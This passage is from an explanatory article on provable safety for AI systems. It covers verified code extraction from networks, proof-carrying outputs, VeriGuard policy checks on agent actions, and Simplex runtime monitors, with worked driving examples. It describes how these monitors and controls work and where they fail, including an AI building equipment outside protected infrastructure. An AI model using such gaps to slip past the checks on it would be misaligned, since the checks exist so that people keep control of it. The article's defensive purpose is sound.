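Knowing when to use the inequality is harder. A layer with 1,000 neurons has 999,000 ordered pairs, and adding an inequality for each would make the verifier much slower. In most pairs the two neurons have little to do with each other, so the inequality would not improve the bound. The verifier needs a quick way to find the few pairs where it would, and a proof that the inequality is valid does not provide one.

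AI agents could look for new inequalities and for ways to choose among them. An agent would propose an inequality, prove it in Lean, add it to a verifier such as Vibecheck and measure the running time on a set of benchmarks. Lean would reject the false inequalities, and the benchmarks would show which of the rest are useless. AI systems can already do each of these steps to some extent, and the result could reduce the number of cases instead of just the labour around them. So far, the closest thing to an AI-discovered algorithm among the VNN-COMP entrants is Vibecheck's "maybe new" solver, and α,β-CROWN still settled more queries without it.

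## Can the system be proved safe without verifying the network?

If a network is too hard to verify, engineers can design the system to be safe whatever the network does. They can replace the network with ordinary code, check each output before using it, or have a simple controller override the network in dangerous situations. All three designs need proofs about programs, and AI provers can increasingly write such proofs. AI provers could therefore make some AI systems much safer while leaving the networks inside them unverified.

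### Tegmark's proposal

In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes taking the network out of the finished system. Developers would use their most powerful networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, have AI systems write the results out as verified code, and deploy that code instead of the networks. A person would write the specification, an AI system would write the code and the proof, and a small checker would confirm the proof. Tegmark says that if a researcher found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for a program and verify it rather than put the researcher on board to steer.

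One objection is that much of what a network has learned may be impossible to write as code. Tegmark replies that cats can't code at all, while people can put a modest fraction of their knowledge into a language such as Python. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing what they have learned and exporting it as code.

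Nobody can test this conjecture yet, and the comparison between cats and people is weak evidence for it. People can recognise a friend's face but can't write down how they do it, and becoming a better programmer doesn't change that. A more intelligent system might export more knowledge in total but a smaller fraction of what it knows. For any particular task, that fraction matters less than whether the system can export the knowledge the task requires. In September 2026, Tegmark still called this kind of self-export the field's "ultimate interpretability challenge" in *Neural network interpretability*.

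The success rates he cites measure how well AI systems write verified code once someone has stated what it should do, not how much of a network's knowledge anyone can extract. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025), language models had to write both code and proof for 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier. AI provers have improved since then, but each of these tasks starts with a finished specification and involves no trained network.

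### What researchers have extracted so far

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, a paper Tegmark co-wrote, turned small trained networks into Python programs automatically. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and store a few numbers as memory. One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at every step. Its memory only ever took values close to four points. Four points can represent two bits, which turned out to be the output digit and the carry. The method, called MIPS, listed how each combination of memory and input leads to the next and searched for short formulas that match:

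- The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of these three are 1.

This is the binary version of the addition method that children learn at school. The researchers then translated the program into Dafny and proved by hand that it adds any two 10-digit binary numbers correctly. A computer could have tested all of the million or so pairs, but a similar proof could cover numbers that are too long to test every pair.

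Another extracted program keeps a running total by starting at 884, subtracting each number it reads, and outputting 884 minus the stored value. Proving it correct takes one invariant, that the stored value always equals 884 minus the total so far. An AI prover should find this invariant easily. Extraction therefore supplied a simple statement of why the program works, which the trained network lacked.

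MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to work out a program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. MIPS had favourable conditions, since Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest network that could learn each task and kept only tasks that a network had learned perfectly. It still failed to extract a program for finding the largest number so far. It also failed on finding the most common digit, because the networks tracked this with continuous quantities and MIPS is designed for whole numbers or bits.

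Later work can deal with that last problem in a different type of network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers. They first translated the whole network into a language whose operations mirror a transformer's. The translation is exact if a rescaling step inside the network can be treated as linear, but it can be enormous. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed everything that barely affected the output, which left three lines that count the characters and choose the most frequent.

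Where a network had learned to handle inputs longer than those in its training, the method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on the six tasks and languages where no network had learned to do this.

Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of random test inputs. A proof about such a program is therefore not a proof about the network. That doesn't matter if the program replaces the network, but someone still has to prove that the program meets a specification. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, although it may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

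In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 summaries of which words each attention head focuses on, and asked it to write Python programs that predict those words from the text alone. The 1,664 programs cost about $150 in total. Replacing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Scores on question-answering tests did not fall significantly until programs replaced more than 30% to 40% of the heads.

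Many of the heads replaced with programs seem to contribute little to the tests. In GPT-2, deleting the heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone, and in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama until roughly a third were gone. The programs also determine only where a head attends. The weights that determine what it passes on are still the learned ones, so the result is still a neural network.

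Developers can skip extraction by having an AI system write the code from the start. *Vulcan* (2025) does this for the rules that computer systems use to make routine decisions. A language model searches for good rules in advance, and no network runs in the live system. The model may write only small functions that rank items or assign them a value, which makes the code safe to run without a separate proof for each function. People have to measure whether a rule makes good decisions.

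Where replacement works, it offers the strongest guarantee of the three designs, because the code meets its specification for every input and no network remains. The guarantee doesn't cover the original network, and the system loses any skill that the code fails to capture. Nothing is lost for binary addition, but none of the extraction methods above has produced a program that can classify photographs or hold a conversation by itself. Sceptics doubt that such programs can be much simpler than the network. Proponents answer that they need to extract only the behaviour required for one task, not everything the network can do. This is more plausible for a flight path than for recognising a pedestrian, which nobody can specify.

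### Checking each output

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend the checking of AI-written proofs to other kinds of answer. The AI system returns its answer with a proof that a machine can check, which they call proof-carrying output.

Finding the shortest route between two towns shows how this works. Suppose the roads are A–B (2 km), B–D (3 km), A–C (4 km) and C–D (4 km), and a network proposes the 5 km route A–B–D. A checker can easily add up the distances, but that doesn't show that no shorter route exists. So the network also returns a number for each town: 0 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 5 for D. The checker confirms that the numbers of neighbouring towns never differ by more than the length of the road between them. The number rises by 5 between A and D, and each road can raise it by at most the road's length, so every route from A to D is at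 least 5 km long.

The same check works on a map with millions of roads, and the checker needs only a few lines of code. An AI prover could prove once that the checker accepts only shortest routes. That proof would hold regardless of how large the network is, how it found the route or how often its developers retrain it.

Proponents also want to use this approach for engineering. Engineers have detailed rules for building safe bridges, covering loads, materials and the limits of their equations. If people wrote these rules in Lean, an AI system that designs bridges could submit each design with a proof that the design follows them. The proof wouldn't show that the rules are right, but human engineers already rely on the same rules.

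*VeriGuard* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It turns a security request in plain language into a small program, called the policy, and a set of formal constraints, then proves that the policy meets the constraints. When the agent runs, the policy checks each action and blocks those it doesn't allow. The proof is about the policy, so it remains valid if someone replaces the agent's model. However, a misreading of the request could produce the wrong constraints, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

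With a verified checker, every accepted output meets the specification. The network may still produce nothing acceptable, and the system then has to try again or do without an answer. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, three attempts all fail in 0.8% of cases. In practice, failures would probably cluster on the hardest questions, where users most want an answer.

This design helps only if checking an answer is easier than producing it, which is not the case in perception. If a network reports that a photograph shows no pedestrian, a checker would have to recognise pedestrians to confirm it. A second sensor can catch some mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs learned perception with a separate safety layer. A car could, for example, reject a report of a clear road if a distance sensor detects something solid ahead. But that check shows only that an object is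 there, and only if the sensor detects it.

For open-ended advice, developers can have other AI systems judge each answer, but this gives no proof. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to make to cloud computing systems. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but it can't guarantee that an approved change does what it should. The probability that the change does so depends on how well people have calibrated the judges.

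Critics also point out that an output can meet its specification and still do harm elsewhere. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the checker would need information about every system the program might affect.

Proponents answer that those other systems should have their own safeguards. A database, a power grid controller or a DNA synthesis machine could reject any request that lacks a proof that the request follows the system's rules. This would require so many proofs that it would be infeasible without cheap proof writing. Owners would also have to replace much of today's infrastructure, and some proponents expect them to do so only after major attacks. Even then, an AI system that built its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure would face no such checks.

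### A verified controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture is a well-established design for machines that move. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. According to *GURU* (2026), others have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft. The high-performance controller can be a neural network, which stays in control only while the monitor keeps it switched in.

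In Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues' *Vehicle*, the car in a crosswind described earlier stays on the road if c(x, y) + 2x − y is always between −1.25 and 1.25, where c(x, y) is the change in velocity the controller outputs. This expression is the car's predicted next position. The limit is 1.25 because the road ends 3 units from the centre, and sensor errors and wind can shift the car by up to 1.75 units from the prediction.

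Daggitt and colleagues use a solver to prove that their network satisfies this condition. A monitor could instead check the condition each time the car steers:

- If |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, the car uses the network's output c(x, y).
- Otherwise, it uses y − 2x.

Suppose x = 2 and y = 1.5. If the network returns −3, the expression is −3 + 4 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the monitor accepts the output. If the network returns −1, the expression is 1.5, and the wind and sensor errors could carry the car to 3.25, off the road. The monitor therefore replaces −1 with 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. This makes the expression zero, so the car ends up within 1.75 units of the centre.

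The proof has two cases. If the monitor accepts the network's output, the condition holds because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor uses the fallback, the expression is zero and the condition holds too. The existing proof shows that any controller satisfying the condition keeps the car on the road, so that proof applies whatever network the car uses, even one with random weights. Someone also has to verify the monitor's code, including its rounding, and make sure it responds in time. This is ordinary software verification, which AI provers can help with.

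The guarantee still depends on the model of the road, the sensor and the wind. If the wind can change by 1.5 per step instead of 1, the car may leave the road even though the monitor works perfectly. Reducing the monitor's limit from 1.25 to 0.75 would fix this, but it would restrict the network further. The original limit already allows the network to aim only for the middle 2.5 units of a road that is 6 units wide.

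This fallback is also unrealistically powerful, because the model puts no limit on how sharply the car can steer. A real fallback needs time and space, so the monitor has to act before the danger is immediate. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the network could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared between checks. By the next check, the car may have travelled 2 metres and reached 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor has to take over if the next obstacle is less than about 27.8 metres away.

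If a slippery road might cut braking from 8 metres per second squared to 4, the threshold rises to about 53.5 metres. The safe controller then takes over from the network much more often, usually on dry roads where the network could safely have continued. *Synergistic Simplex* describes one attempt to reduce these unnecessary interventions, the Neural Simplex design, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the learned one.

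A car that brakes too often may be safe but useless. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work of this kind focuses on avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable part of the road, and tends not to check whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with the time or energy it has left. The proof also doesn't show that the network drives well. If the network is terrible, the fallback could drive the entire journey.

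The design also needs a safe action that is simple enough to verify. A car can often stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its safe controller must keep it flying. A second copy of the same software doesn't help, since both copies have the same faults. *GURU* reports that such shared faults are the main concern with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the established defence is a backup with a different design.

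AI systems may be able to supply some of these backups. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of small neural networks without training them. The networks are small enough to verify, and a program checks their behaviour against a mathematical model of the task. All 18 runs of one experiment produced an optimal policy, and the paper suggests using such policies as safe fallbacks.

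The monitor must also detect when the system is close to danger. If it gets the distance to the next obstacle from the same camera network that steers the car, one perception error can cause both the monitor and the steering to go wrong. A chatbot has an easy fallback, because it can always decline to answer, but its monitor would need a precise definition of a dangerous answer, which nobody has.
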